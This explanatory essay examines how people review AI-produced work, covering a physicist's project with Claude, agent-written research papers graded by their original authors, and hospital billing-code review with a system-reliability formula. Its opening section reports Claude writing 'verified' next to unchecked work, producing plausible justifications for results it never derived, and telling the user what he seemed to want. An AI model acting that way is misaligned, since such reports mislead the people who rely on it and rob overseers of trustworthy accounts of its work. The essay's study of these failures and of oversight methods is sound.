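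None of these signs exposed the most serious error, which was in the central formula that everything else depended on. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first, then needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. No one could have judged the work by its plots alone either, because the correct final plot looks similar to the faked one.

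Asking Claude to look for mistakes did not solve the problem. It tended to stop after finding one error, and after a few days of corrections it reported that none were left. It also wrote "verified" next to things it had not checked and produced plausible justifications for results it had not derived. If Schwartz pressed it long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want.

More specific requests worked better. When Schwartz told Claude to compare the draft with its own notes, file by file, it often found formulas that didn't match. He also named standard tests in the field, such as checking whether the result reduces to a known formula in a simpler case. Each of these tests revealed bugs, and Claude could run one in about five minutes. GPT and Gemini caught more errors, although all three models missed some terms. The models lacked Schwartz's knowledge of what to test and what a real result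 should look like.

He considers the finished paper a valuable contribution and estimates it would have taken him three to five months without AI. The model therefore saved him time even with the supervision it needed, but the two weeks included careful checking that few people could do.

### When the reviewers wrote the original study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, used reviewers who knew the exact question. Researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, provided the central questions of two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, and the original authors graded the results.

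The agents did all the engineering, from repairing crashed machines to running hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data from a model's internal workings, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Checking the paper's numbers against the log would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the reasoning.

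AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' objections, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experts mainly added a judgement about which objections were fatal.

Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether these reviewers, human or AI, would have accepted a good one. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found similar weaknesses.

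Less closely matched reviewers would probably have been less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

### What to send with an escalated case

"Please check this report" leaves the coder to find the problem again from the beginning. The manager should instead send:

- the exact claim or decision in doubt, and what depends on it
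- the original discharge letter and the relevant coding rules, since a summary by the model may leave out the detail that matters
- the raw result files and the log, if the question involves a number
- the signal that led her to escalate, such as four different codes in ten answers
- what she has already tried, including every wording, every answer and any checks that passed

Nobody seems to have tested a complete package like this, but there is some evidence for including the signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three other models. Their diagnostic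 reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other physicians. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning on each case from that of the general accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong answer could do harm, so the manager should describe what the signal measured instead of just marking a code as safe.

The coder should decide before seeing the model's answer, because that answer can influence the coder's own. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. This helps only partly. The dermatology physicians all answered first, but in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and the system was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer.

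Whether the specialist or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less than whether the specialist does any independent work. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

For a billing code, the manager can divide the material into two files. The first contains the letter, the rules and the question. After writing down a code, the coder opens the second, which contains the program's answers and the signal. If the codes differ, the coder should point to the sentence in the letter or the rule that decides between them. An expert can't repeat two weeks of physics, but could write down beforehand which tests the result must pass and roughly how large it should be.

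A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. For example, the page of the coding manual is more useful to the coder than a persuasive explanation of it.

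### Measuring the program and the coder together

The hospital needs to know how often the final code is right, whoever chose it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for measuring this. If c is the share of outputs accepted without review, a the accuracy of those outputs, and h the accuracy of the final result on reviewed ones, the reliability of the whole system is

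R = ca + (1 − c)h

In the worked example, the hospital accepts 850 codes, 810 of them correct, and the coder reviews the other 150. With a perfect coder, R is 96%. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the dermatology study, h is only about 67% and R is 91.1%, barely above the 90% the program achieves alone.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. One of the questions was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers with low stated confidence would go to a clinician. The researchers set each system's confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on R reached a target of 76%.

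Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but to qualify, Sonnet 5 needed a clinician to review 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

These figures assume that clinicians would resolve 90% of the escalated cases correctly, but no clinician reviewed any. The assumption also limits the reliability of every system to at most 90%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculated how low the clinicians' success rate, h, could fall before each system no longer qualified. For the 15 qualifying systems, this minimum ranged from 66% to 89%. GPT-5.6 Luna, at 89%, would fail if clinicians did only slightly worse than assumed. They might well do worse, because escalated cases tend to be harder than average.

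The manager can measure h instead of assuming it. After telling the coder that the queue will contain test cases, she could add some codes known to be right and some known to be wrong. She then counts how many of the wrong codes the coder corrects and how many of the right ones the coder changes. With 50 wrong codes, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The wrong codes should be mistakes the program has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

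### When the model is better than the specialist

On some tasks, the model is right more often than the person reviewing it. In the dermatology study, the AI system was right in about 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. The physicians corrected 31 of its errors but were wrong in 67 decisions that it got right. However, the questions came from public benchmarks, and the underlying model may have been trained on some of them.

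*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians working with and without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the collaborative approach also did not clearly beat the AI alone. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two.

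Removing the specialist makes sense only if someone has shown that the model is better on this kind of case, under the conditions in which the hospital will use it. Even then, the model could miss a rule that only this hospital follows.

The specialist can check the model's answer instead of competing with the model on its strongest task. Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Schwartz, for example, got the hardest integral in his project from GPT, but he knew which tests the finished formula had to pass. The coder can likewise check whether the letter belongs to the right patient, whether it mentions the operation on the bill and whether the cited rule is still in force.

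Limiting when the coder can overrule the program may also help. If the program has a better record on a type of code, the coder would need a strong reason to change its answer, such as a sentence in the letter that contradicts the code, rather than just a difference of opinion. This requirement should prevent some of the false alarms, though it could also stop the coder from acting on a correct hunch they can't yet justify. In that case, the coder could hold the bill and ask the surgeon.

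Some errors will get past both the model and the coder and show up only in the results, so the manager should follow a random sample of accepted billing codes through to the insurer's decision or a later audit. Payment alone doesn't prove that a code was right, because an insurer may pay a wrong bill. If the coder has no test to apply and no outcome to compare with, the coder's signature adds little evidence, and the manager should treat the output as unreviewed.
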